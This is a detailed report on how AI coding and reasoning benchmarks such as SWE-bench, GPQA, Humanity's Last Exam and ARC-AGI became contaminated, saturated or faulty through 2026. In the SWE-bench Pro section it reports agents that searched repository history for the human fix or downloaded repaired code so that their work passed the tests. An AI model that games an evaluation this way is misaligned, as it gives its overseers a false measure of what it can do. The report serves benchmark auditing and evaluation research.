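This is a problem for methods that look for memorised questions, because the models improved on questions they had seen no duplicates of. A fresh copy of the benchmark, like GSM1k, might not reveal the advantage either. The researchers call this effect "shallow generalization", meaning that models improve across a benchmark but not on related ones.

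The evidence for the second half of that definition is weaker. The related test for MuSR was so hard that Olmo 3 scored near chance, so the test might not have shown a real improvement. Duplicates of MBPP raised the score on a related test, HumanEval, from 55% to 67%, while duplicates of ZebraLogic didn't help even on ZebraLogic. For one of the three models, part of the MuSR gain came from a decline in the comparison model's score. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that benchmark gains are partly shallow, but not that they are illusory.

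### Private tests and new questions

A private test set prevents people from copying questions onto the web, although Akhtar and colleagues found no sign across 60 benchmarks that keeping tests private delays saturation. Scale AI kept GSM1k private but had to send it to commercial developers to test their models. It held back some extra problems so it could later check whether the rest had leaked. It also promised to publish everything by June 2025, or earlier if three independently developed open models reached 95%. Until a private test is published, outsiders can't check its answer key.

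A benchmark can also keep adding questions. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) collects programming problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, and records the date of each. Researchers can then test a model only on problems published after its training data ends, or look for contamination by comparing its scores on earlier and later problems. One DeepSeek model solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none of those from September. Mistral's Codestral scored 36.5% on problems from before February 2024 and 28.3% on later ones.

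A drop like Codestral's could also mean that the later problems were harder. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) separates difficulty from contamination by using control models whose training data ends after the last problem. Suppose a model falls from 40% to 30% at its cutoff date, while the controls fall from 60% to 53% on the same problems. The controls could have seen the problems from both periods, so their 7-point fall reflects difficulty, and only about 3 points of the other model's fall might come from contamination. The study found that later contests were harder. For one version of DeepSeek-V3, the remaining difference was about 5 points, with a 95% interval from −1 to 12, which is too uncertain to count as a detection.

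A set of dated questions stays new only if someone keeps adding to it and researchers use the latest questions. *USA*, a September 2026 paper on training language agents, used a release of LiveCodeBench with 1,055 problems, the last of them from April 2025. A model with training data from after that month could have been trained on all of them.

*LiveBench* (2024) replaces about a sixth of its questions in each monthly update, so the whole test changes in roughly six months. It draws on recent mathematics competitions, research papers and news. The first update added a spatial reasoning task, and the second replaced 132 of 1,000 questions. *Position* (2026), a paper on claims of record scores, reports that LiveBench has seven categories, up from six at launch.

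Such changes make scores from different months hard to compare. If a sixth of the questions change and a model scores 12 points lower on them, its overall score falls by 2 points although the model is the same. The organisers can correct for this by running older models on each new edition, but only while those models remain available.

Yearly exams have the same problem, though they are shorter tests. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high school students, has two papers of 15 problems each year. Nobody can train a model on the problems before the exam, but solutions appear online soon afterwards, so older editions need the same protection as any other public test. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checked its training tasks for overlap with the 2024 and 2025 exams, comparing meaning as well as wording.

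On a 30-problem test, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, and the difference between two years' scores has a margin of about 20 points. A model that scores 90% one year and 75% the next may have benefited from contamination the first time, faced harder problems the second time, or had better luck with the first set.

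## SWE-bench and its variants, 2023 to 2026

SWE-bench measures whether an AI system can repair real software. Its tasks come from public code that AI developers also train on, so the answers can reach the training data, as they did with older tests. Grading is harder than on a multiple-choice exam because a bug can have many correct fixes, and the automated tests have to accept all of them. The original benchmark appeared in 2023, a cleaned-up version called SWE-bench Verified in 2024, and a harder one, SWE-bench Pro, in 2025. OpenAI helped make Verified, dropped it in favour of Pro in February 2026, and stopped recommending Pro that July.

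### From bug report to test task

Programmers store and share code on the website GitHub. Each project has a repository, which holds its files and a record of every change. Users report bugs or ask for features in posts called issues. Programmers respond with pull requests, proposed changes that the project's maintainers can merge into the code. A pull request often includes tests, short programs that check whether the code now does what it should.

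Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, turned these records into tasks. One issue in SymPy, a mathematics library, reports that a function called kernS crashes on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)". The model gets the text of the issue and the repository as it was before the fix. It has to write a patch, which lists the lines to remove and add. The harness applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen:

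- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the human fix is in place. In the SymPy task, such a test checks that kernS returns the right expression for that input.
- Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the human fix. If one of them fails now, the patch has broken something else.

The model solves the task only if every test in both groups passes.

SWE-bench draws its tasks from about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects. It includes only those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. At least one test also had to fail without the human fix and pass with it. This left 2,294 tasks. The average repository has 438,000 lines of code, and the average human fix changes 33 of them. Because the process needs little human work, the benchmark's creators expected to keep adding issues from after a model's training date.

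A drawback of these tests is that contributors wrote them to check their own fixes, not other people's. In about 60% of the tasks, only one test checks whether the bug is gone.

### Launch scores and better harnesses

The best model of 2023, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 45 tasks, or 1.96%. The harness was partly responsible for the low score, because it did not let the model open files or run code. A search program chose files that shared words with the issue, and the model wrote its patch in one go. In the set-up that produced the 1.96% score, the search found at least one of the files that needed changing for only 35% of the tasks. When Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 the right files, it solved 4.8% of the tasks.

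Later harnesses let the model work as an agent that browses the repository, runs commands and reacts to the results. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier selection of 300 tasks, GPT-4's score rose from 2.7% with an early harness to 28.3% with a later one, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). By August 2024 the best agents solved 20% of the full benchmark.

### SWE-bench Verified

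OpenAI treats a model's ability to act on its own as a safety risk and used SWE-bench to track it, so it needed a test that didn't underestimate its models. It found that some tasks were nearly impossible. In one, a user of the machine learning library scikit-learn reports that a function ignores its "copy" setting. The hidden test requires the function to issue a warning with the exact wording that the programmers had agreed on in a discussion the model can't read.

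OpenAI worked with the SWE-bench team to have 93 software developers check 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers rated each task separately, and a severe rating from any one of them was enough to remove it. They flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks for these or other faults, and admitted that removing a task over a single severe rating was probably too strict. It chose 500 of the roughly 540 remaining tasks, keeping as many of the time-consuming ones as it could. Even so, the reviewers estimated that 196 of the 500 would take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes, and only 45 would take more than an hour.

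GPT-4o solved 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 16% of the original benchmark. Verified had a larger share of short tasks, which explains some of the difference. But scores were also higher among tasks of similar length, as expected if the reviewers had removed impossible tasks rather than hard ones.

### The audit of February 2026

SWE-bench Verified scores became standard in announcements of new models. Progress then slowed, and the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks were holding scores back and published its findings in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

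OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found material faults in 82 of the 138 tasks, or 59.4%. In 49 tasks, the tests required code details that a correct solution doesn't need. In 26, the tests checked for features that the task description didn't mention. The other seven had assorted problems.

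A task from Pylint, a program that checks Python code, shows the first fault. The issue is a request for a diagram tool to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The hidden tests import a function named get_annotation, but that name does not appear in the issue. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests run. A SymPy task shows the second fault. The original pull request fixed three bugs in one function, and the task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described bug and failed on the other two.

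All 82 tasks had passed the 2024 review, in which one severe rating out of three would have removed them. Over-strict tests are apparently hard to notice until someone sees a correct solution fail. The 59.4% figure does not apply to the other 362 tasks, which o3 had solved reliably. The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the full 500.

OpenAI also found contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, requires a setting called edit_only that the task description does not specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 wrote that Django introduced this setting around version 4.1.

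To see how far the problem went, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over several turns. Other models judged how much task-specific detail the answers contained and whether the questions had revealed it. All three models could reproduce parts of the description or the human fix for some of the tasks. OpenAI published examples but no count, so the test establishes that all three had trained on some of the material, but not how many points they gained from it.

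OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro. The same probe had found fewer and milder cases of recall on Pro, and no model had produced a complete fix word for word.

### SWE-bench Pro

Scale AI, the company behind GSM1k, had released Pro in September 2025. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, describe 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories in three sets:

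| Set | Tasks | Repositories | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 | Anyone can download the tasks |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 | Private, for checking later whether models have overfitted to the public set |
| Commercial | 276 | 18, bought from startups | Private, with published scores |

The public and held-out sets use code under copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this to discourage companies from training on the code, but the deterrent is only a legal one, since the code remains on the open web.

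Pro's tasks are also larger. In Verified, 161 of the 500 fixes change only one or two lines. Every fix in Pro changes at least ten lines, and the average is 107 lines in four files.

The makers tried to prevent the earlier versions' faults by adding a list of requirements to each task and, where needed, the names that the tests expect. One task is to add Google Books as a data source for Open Library, an online book catalogue, and its requirements give the exact name of a function the model has to write. When the researchers removed these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. They attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions, although the extra instructions probably also make the tasks easier.

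OpenAI reports that scores on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but the starting point makes the rise look steeper than it was. GPT-5 scored the 23.3% at a medium effort setting, with a spending limit of $2 per task. Without that limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 already scored 43.6% in Deng and colleagues' main results. The limit alone had lowered Claude Sonnet 4's score by about 25 points. The 80.3% comes from Anthropic's own test of Claude Mythos 5, a model that only selected partners can use. Measured from 43.6%, the rise is about 37 points instead of 57, which is still very fast.

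Results also depend on who runs the test. In June 2026, Wombatech's score-tracking page, *SWE-bench Pro*, listed GPT-5.4 as the best model in Scale AI's standard harness, at 59.1%, and Claude Opus 4.6 as the best on the commercial set, at 47.1%. Neither score is for Mythos 5, so the gap from its 80.3% reflects different models as well as different harnesses.

Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 scored 53.4% on the public set, and the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, measured 56.7% using its own harness. The model's score on the commercial set is 6 to 10 points lower. Contamination of the public tasks would produce such a gap, but so would harder commercial tasks. The commercial score also has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, because the set has only 276 tasks.

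### Fixes left in the repository

A model can look up a fix during the test instead of remembering it. Some harnesses gave agents a copy of the repository whose history included later changes, among them the fix. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes agents that searched this history for the human fix or tried to download the repaired code from GitHub. The center hid the history, blocked GitHub's addresses and published the corrected files. It warned that stronger models might find other ways around the test.

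With these routes closed, GPT-5.4 scored 54.7% in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, compared with the 57.7% OpenAI had reported. Looking up answers therefore can't account for much of that score. The same model scored 50.5% in a plain command-line harness, so the choice of harness mattered more than the fixes. This check doesn't cover the later models that scored near 80%.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, removed SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

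### The audit of July 2026

Less than five months after recommending SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter checked the 731 public tasks and models' attempts at them, and marked 286 tasks as possibly broken. For those tasks, AI agents inspected the repositories and ran the tests, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286.

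The agents and the researcher judged 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the public set, to be broken. The engineers judged 249, or 34.1%, to be broken. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%.

Two of the four kinds of fault had already been found in Verified. Some tests were too strict, and some descriptions left out something the tests required. The third kind was misleading descriptions. Verdent's *What is SWE-bench Pro* gives an example in which the instructions ask for one space at the start of a line but the hidden test requires two. The fourth kind could raise a model's score, because some tests checked so little that an incomplete fix would pass.

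OpenAI retracted its recommendation and called for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the retraction to 8 July, the same week OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol. That model scored 64.6% on Pro, well behind Anthropic's best. OpenAI therefore had an interest in the outcome, which is a reason to check the audit's reasoning but isn't evidence that its findings are wrong.

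### Scores above the ceiling

Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on Verified, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 7 April, six weeks after OpenAI dropped the benchmark. If nobody could solve the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. Slow progress up to February 2026 had seemed consistent with that limit, with the best models just under 81%. One commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, had assumed that Verified levelled off well below 100% and had not been sure that a score as high as Mythos Preview's was possible.

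| Date | Model | Verified | Pro, public set |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 53.4% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 77.8% |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 80.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 96.0% | 79.2% |

The June figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The 96.0%, from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, was the highest Verified score in a developer's own report by that date. It is an average over five runs and corresponds to 480 tasks. Even if Opus 5 solved all 418 tasks without a known fault, it must also have passed 62 of the 82 faulty ones. The same calculation for Pro depends on whose count of broken tasks is used:

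| Audit | Faulty tasks | Ceiling if all are unsolvable | Highest score | Faulty tasks passed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 82 of 500 | 83.6% | 96.0% | 62 |
| Pro, engineers' count | 249 of 731 | 65.9% | 80.3% | 105 |
| Pro, OpenAI's estimate | about 219 of 731 | 70% | 80.3% | 75 |
| Pro, count by agents and researcher | 200 of 731 | 72.6% | 80.3% | 56 |

Part of the excess on Pro comes from counting tasks whose tests check too little. A complete fix still passes those tests, so the tasks don't lower the ceiling. The engineers gave this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, and the agents in 4.1%, or about 30. Leaving these tasks out of the faulty total raises the ceiling to 75% by the engineers' count and 77% by the agents'. To score 80.3%, a model would then have to pass 36 of the remaining faulty tasks by the first count or 26 by the second, far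 fewer than the 62 on Verified.

Weak tests inflate scores on Verified, but they don't explain the puzzle there. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reports in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass Verified's tests. The patches came from agents of mid-2024 to late 2025, which had no chance to revise their work after feedback as a human programmer would. By that measure, a score of 60% would mean usable patches for about 30% of the tasks. But the faults in the 82 tasks mostly lower scores, because a test that requires get_annotation will fail any patch without it, however good the rest is.

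Luck alone cannot explain how Opus 5 passed 62 of the 82 faulty tasks. If it had a 50% chance of guessing the unstated requirement in each task, it would pass about 41, and averaging over five runs would keep the result close to that. It must have met most of these requirements reliably, either by working them out or by already knowing them.

A model could probably work out some of the unstated requirements. OpenAI concedes that a model might think of creating a function called get_annotation, and a thorough programmer who opens the SymPy function to fix one bug might notice the other two. In the July audit, OpenAI had its agents study the surrounding code to separate real gaps in a description from ones that a careful reader could fill. It describes no such step for the February audit, which may therefore have counted as faulty some tasks that a better model could solve fairly. Epoch AI's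 *SWE-bench Verified* estimated earlier that 5% to 10% of the tasks have errors. That would put the ceiling between 90% and 95%, and Opus 5 would be only slightly above it.

The other possible explanation for the improvement is that models memorised the fixes, and the evidence for this conflicts. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 used knowledge of a later Django release, and that a Claude model could quote one fix, including the programmer's comment. Anthropic screened Mythos Preview's patches for memorisation. According to notes on the company's report titled *SWE-bench*, a Claude model estimated the probability that each patch came from memory, looking for copied code and distinctive comments and ignoring similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Anthropic concluded that contamination did not explain the improvement.

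That screening should catch a model that recites a fix. It is less likely to catch one that remembers only that Django has an edit_only setting and then writes its own code. Remembering that much is enough to pass some of the faulty tasks. *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis of Mythos Preview's results, also points to possible memorisation. It places the model about three months ahead of the trend on Pro, but only a month or two ahead on many other benchmarks.

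Results on newly written tasks suggest that recall isn't the main reason for the recent gains. DeepSWE contains 113 programming tasks that its makers wrote from scratch to avoid contamination. Between Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, Anthropic's scores rose by 9.8 points on DeepSWE, 10.0 on SWE-bench Pro and 7.4 on SWE-bench Verified. If Opus 5 had only remembered more fixes, it should have gained much less on DeepSWE. The DeepSWE figure is imprecise because there are so few tasks, and both models' scores could still be too high even if the improvement is real.

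The most likely explanation for the 96.0% is therefore that the February audit identified real faults, but these did not necessarily make the tasks unsolvable, and stronger models got past many of them by inference, recall or both. Separate scores for the 82 tasks, from models with different training dates, would help show how much inference and recall each contributed. In the meantime, 83.6% should not be used as the ceiling of Verified, and a difference between 93% and 96% is weak evidence of which model is the better programmer.

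### Who went on reporting the scores

Both benchmarks stayed in use after OpenAI's withdrawal. Anthropic published scores on both in July 2026, after both audits. Its June report had included Verified in the summary table, with a score of 80.6% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and a blank for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In July, Anthropic gave its Verified score only in the detailed results and kept Pro at the top of the summary.

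Epoch AI still runs Verified but labels it "Flawed". It runs only 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 don't work reliably on its computers. OpenAI similarly tested GPT-5 on 477 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, although later Anthropic models have attempted all 500. Epoch AI also deletes the later history from each repository and cuts off network access. In February 2026 it rebuilt its harness and retested the main models. Their scores rose significantly, so its results from before and after the change aren't directly comparable.

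The SWE-bench team worked with OpenAI on the 2024 clean-up and has since repaired many of the tasks that would not run. Scale AI acknowledged the main weakness of SWE-bench Pro before anyone audited it. In their 2025 paper, Deng and colleagues list reliance on the projects' own tests as a limitation, because a correct solution may fail them, and suggest adding reviews of code quality.

The Center for AI Safety had replaced Verified with Pro on its public dashboard because the best models were nearing the limit of the older test. Other developers also kept using Pro after the July audit. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), which introduced a model for scientific work in August, includes a Pro score and describes the benchmark's 1,865 tasks as "human-verified". Its developers had changed the official test files so that agents could not read the answers from the project's history.

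## Successors built to be hard: GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI, 2023 to 2026

After GPT-4 scored highly on MMLU in 2023, two new exams used questions screened for difficulty before release. GPQA tested its questions on educated people from other fields, and Humanity's Last Exam tested its questions on the best models of the day. ARC-AGI, which dates from 2019, instead uses puzzles that people find easy and that can't have been in a model's training data.

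### GPQA: hard for outsiders, answerable by experts

Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) collected 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry for *GPQA* from people who had doctorates or were working toward them. Other experts in the same field answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from other fields got 34% right, despite having full access to the web and spending more than half an hour per question on average. The best GPT-4 set-up scored 39%, compared with 25% for guessing.

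Testing both experts and outsiders helps to distinguish hard questions from flawed ones. A question that everybody fails may have a wrong answer in the key. If experts reach the listed answer independently and outsiders with a search engine don't, the question is probably sound and difficult. The evidence is weaker where experts gave a wrong answer, which happened a third of the time, although they later recognised some of these as their own mistakes.

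Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Choosing questions this way raises the experts' scores and lowers the non-experts' compared with how they would do on fresh questions, so neither group's score is a fair human baseline.

GPT-5.6 Sol had reached about 94% on Diamond by August 2026. Diamond has only 198 questions, so the margin of error at that level is about 3 points either way, which is too wide to separate the leading models. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several benchmarks, because models had saturated it.

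### Humanity's Last Exam: questions that models failed

Scale Labs, the research arm of Scale AI, says it made Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) with the Center for AI Safety because of the decline of MMLU and GPQA. The exam has 2,500 questions from mathematics, the sciences and the humanities, some with images, and its makers intended it to be the last academic exam of its kind for AI.

Experts around the world competed for a $500,000 prize pool by writing questions for *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Before anyone could submit a question, an automatic check tested it on several leading models, including GPT-4o and o1. A question with a short exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. Of about 70,000 attempted submissions, about 13,000 passed the check and went to human reviewers.

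The best score on the full exam at launch was o1's 8.0%. The score was low partly because o1 was one of the models used to filter out questions that models could answer. It still scored above zero partly because a model can answer the same question differently on different attempts. But DeepSeek-R1, which was not used in the filtering, scored about the same on the text-only questions, so the exam was hard for models in general, not only for those used to filter it.

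### How the filter collects wrong answers

Filtering against models has the side effect of favoring questions with wrong answer keys. If a model answers such a question correctly, the check records a failure and the question passes as a hard one. Faulty questions therefore pass almost automatically, even if they are easy.

HLE's numbers illustrate how strong this effect can be. If 2,000 of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key, the error rate would be just under 3%, which is low for questions at this level. If all 2,000 passed the check, they would make up 15% of the 13,000 questions that passed. The real share could differ, because writers could submit several versions of one question and the reviewers rejected many of the questions that passed. The effect also grows as models improve. If the models had eliminated 95% of the attempts, the same 2,000 faulty questions would have been more than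 half of the 3,500 left.

Only the human reviewers could catch such questions, and they did not have to verify a question's full explanation if that would take more than five minutes.

### FutureHouse's audit and the makers' reply

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, noticed odd questions while testing its agents on HLE. It had biology and chemistry experts check the answers with help from its own software. They found that published research directly contradicted 29% (±3.7 points) of the answers to text-only questions in the two subjects. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the company also released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

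One question in Humanity's Last Exam asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer is oganesson. FutureHouse objected that scientists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, that it is predicted to be a solid, and that published tables of the Earth's noble gases leave it out. FutureHouse thought the incentive to write questions that models fail had encouraged trick questions like this one.

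Phan and colleagues responded with their own review of questions in biology, chemistry and health. Experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25% when one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question, a rule closer to FutureHouse's method. FutureHouse's interval starts at 25.3%, so most of the dispute is about how many experts have to object before a question counts as faulty. Phan and colleagues estimated the disagreement across the whole public exam at 15.4%. They also announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep updating.

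Phan and colleagues defend these rates of disagreement as normal for expert-level tests, since physicians, for example, often disagree about complex cases. That may explain the disagreement, but it doesn't make the scores more meaningful. If qualified people dispute the listed answer, a model that gives that answer hasn't shown that it knows more than a model that gives another. A model marked wrong on every disputed question could score at most about 85%.

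HLE-Diamond, a refined set from the same two organisations, has 500 questions that mainly test reasoning and 500 that mainly test knowledge. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the full exam with HLE-Diamond in its Index. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% without tools, and GPT-6 Astra scored 64%. Both scored 78% on the reasoning half, but only 58% and 50% respectively on the knowledge half. Obscure facts like the oganesson one are hard for a model to recall without tools and hard for a question writer to get right, so the lower scores may reflect gaps in the models' knowledge, remaining errors in the answer key, or both.

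### ARC-AGI: puzzles with a new rule each time

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, introduced ARC-AGI in 2019 to test how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule, which might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. The solver needs only elementary ideas such as counting and symmetry.

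*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these puzzles, reports that scores on the first version stayed below 20% until 2024. The top score in that year's competition, which limited entrants' computing power, was 55.5%. In December, Chollet's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with about 170 times as much computation.

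The second version kept the grids. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) says its makers wanted fewer tasks that near-trivial methods could solve, and tested the puzzles on a large and varied group of people. This testing protected the benchmark from the problem HLE ran into, because people would have failed a broken puzzle too. o3 scored 3%. The winner of the 2025 competition reached 24%, again with limited computing power. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

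The third version, from March 2026, replaced the grids with small games, the first major change of format since 2019. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, lists exploration, planning, memory and working out a goal among the abilities the games require that the older puzzles did not.

### What an ARC-AGI-3 score measures

A score of 70% on ARC-AGI-3 does not mean that a model solved 70% of the games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a measure called Relative Human Action Efficiency. If a good human player finishes a level in h actions and the model needs a actions, the model's score for the level is

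score = (h/a)²

up to a limit of 115% for beating the human. A level that the model never finishes earns nothing. The official score averages these results over levels and games.

| Model's actions compared with the human's | Score for the level |
|---|---|
| Ten times as many | 1% |
| Twice as many | 25% |
| 1.2 times as many | 69% |
| The same number | 100% |

Frontier models scored below 1% at launch, while people could solve every game. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard harness. If it was equally efficient on every level, it needed about 19% more actions than the human baseline. The rise looks steeper because the score squares efficiency. Without squaring, average efficiency would have been at most 10% at launch and at most 84% in November, which is still a large improvement in eight months.

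ARC Prize verified that the same model scored 100% in a harness adapted for OpenAI's models. The change of harness therefore raised its score by almost 30 points. Comparisons between companies should use the standard harness, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 79%, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

No frontier model reached 1% at the full launch, but that result describes general-purpose models and not everything that AI could do at the time. In a preview of a few games in 2025, a small system that learned by trial and error reached 12.58%. The preview used different games, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

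### An automated audit of 168 benchmarks

For *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used a model to check 168 benchmarks, whereas FutureHouse had needed specialists to check two subjects of one exam. Five developers had used some of these benchmarks in recent model releases, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and the rest came from a major machine learning conference.

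For each benchmark, one AI agent downloads the files and sorts them into a common format. A second agent reads each task and looks for three kinds of fault: instructions that leave out something necessary, a software environment that lacks what the task requires, and grading that rejects good answers or accepts bad ones. It rates each fault as minor or major and has to cite the file that supports its finding. A major fault means that the task can't be solved as it stands. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7.

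The audit found major faults in 8,819 of 34,285 tasks, or 25.7%, and only minor ones in another 15.1%.

| Field | Tasks checked | Share with a major fault |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment | 3,900 | 42.2% |
| Medicine | 4,014 | 41.5% |
| Professional work | 1,160 | 38.4% |
| Science | 3,233 | 25.7% |
| Images and other media | 8,330 | 24.7% |
| Agents and tool use | 3,337 | 20.6% |
| Document retrieval | 2,210 | 17.1% |
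| Coding | 5,041 | 14.1% |
| Mathematics | 3,060 | 13.2% |

These figures depend on whether the auditing model was right. Human experts reviewed 56 of its major findings, from 12 benchmarks that developers often report. They fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. If those rates held for all its major findings, 19% to 23% of tasks would have a confirmed major fault. The auditor also misses faults. It found 14 of the 21 problems that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, had independently fixed. Without access to OpenAI's article on SWE-bench Verified, it also flagged the Pylint and SymPy tasks that the article used as examples of bad grading.

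The headline figure is probably close to correct, although "major" is too strong. Claude Opus 5 passed most of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI's engineers had judged faulty, and some of the tasks in this audit may also be solvable. The method has clearly improved since 2024, when Claude 3 Opus flagged many sound MMLU questions as faulty.

In a second mode, the auditor also reads records of models attempting the tasks. This exposed more major faults on nearly every benchmark where the researchers tried it. When they removed the flagged tasks, average scores on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 rose by almost 10%. The researchers report a test that provides evidence against another explanation for the rise, that the auditor was more likely to flag tasks it had seen models fail. Removing such tasks would raise the averages even if the tasks had no faults.

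### GDPval and tests of professional work

Exam questions have short answers that a program can check, but most skilled work doesn't. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025) has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, based on the real work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. A task might call for a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experts in the occupation compare the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one.

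This takes a lot of expert time. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average, so producing one human answer to each would take over 9,000 hours. Experts then have to compare the work again for every new model. OpenAI also built an automated grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time. The experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so even expert grading leaves a lot of room for differences in taste.

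OpenAI published 220 of the tasks. Artificial Analysis runs them with a panel of models as judges, but it removed this test from its Index in October 2026. The largest test of office work in the Index is now AA-Briefcase, which Artificial Analysis built itself. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes 91 tasks set in four business projects, where a model has to search through thousands of emails, spreadsheets and transcripts. Three models from different companies share the judging, to limit any bias toward models from a judge's own company.

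The result is an Elo rating, a scale borrowed from chess on which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side wins. Under the usual formula, a gap of D points gives the stronger side an expected win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

GPT-6 Astra's rating was about 85 points above GPT-5.6 Sol's, which corresponds to winning about 62% of comparisons. Elo ratings have no maximum, and judges can still prefer one good report to another, so ratings can keep rising after every model does the work acceptably. Saturation would then be harder to notice.

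Running the tests also costs money. At its highest effort setting, Claude Opus 5.5 cost an average of $10.04 per task across the whole Index and scored 58. At its lowest, it cost an average of $0.98 per task and scored 35, so a tester who could afford only the lowest setting would see a much lower score for the same model.

Tests with private questions or answers made up 20% of the Index's weight in version 4.1, 40% in September 2026 and 60% in October. Artificial Analysis made the change to stop developers from gaming the tests. It publishes its grading instructions and a small sample of AA-Briefcase, but outsiders can't check whether a private task leaves out something the judges expect, or whether the judges are right. FutureHouse could audit HLE only because HLE's questions and answers were public. The automated audit found major faults in 38.4% of tasks in professional work, the kind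 of work now moving into private tests.

### Do successors wear out faster and faster?

| Benchmark | First score | Latest score | Set-up of the latest score | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Below 20% (2019 to 2023) | 87.5% (December 2024) | o3, with very high computing power | About 61 from launch |
| GPQA | 39% (November 2023) | About 94% (August 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol, Diamond questions only | 33 |
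| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (January 2025) | 74.2% (November 2026) | Claude Fable 5.2, with tools | 22 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (May 2025) | 95.8% (November 2026) | GPT-6.2 Astra, run verified by ARC Prize | 18 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Below 1% (March 2026) | 70.3% (November 2026) | GPT-6.2 Astra, standard harness | 8 |
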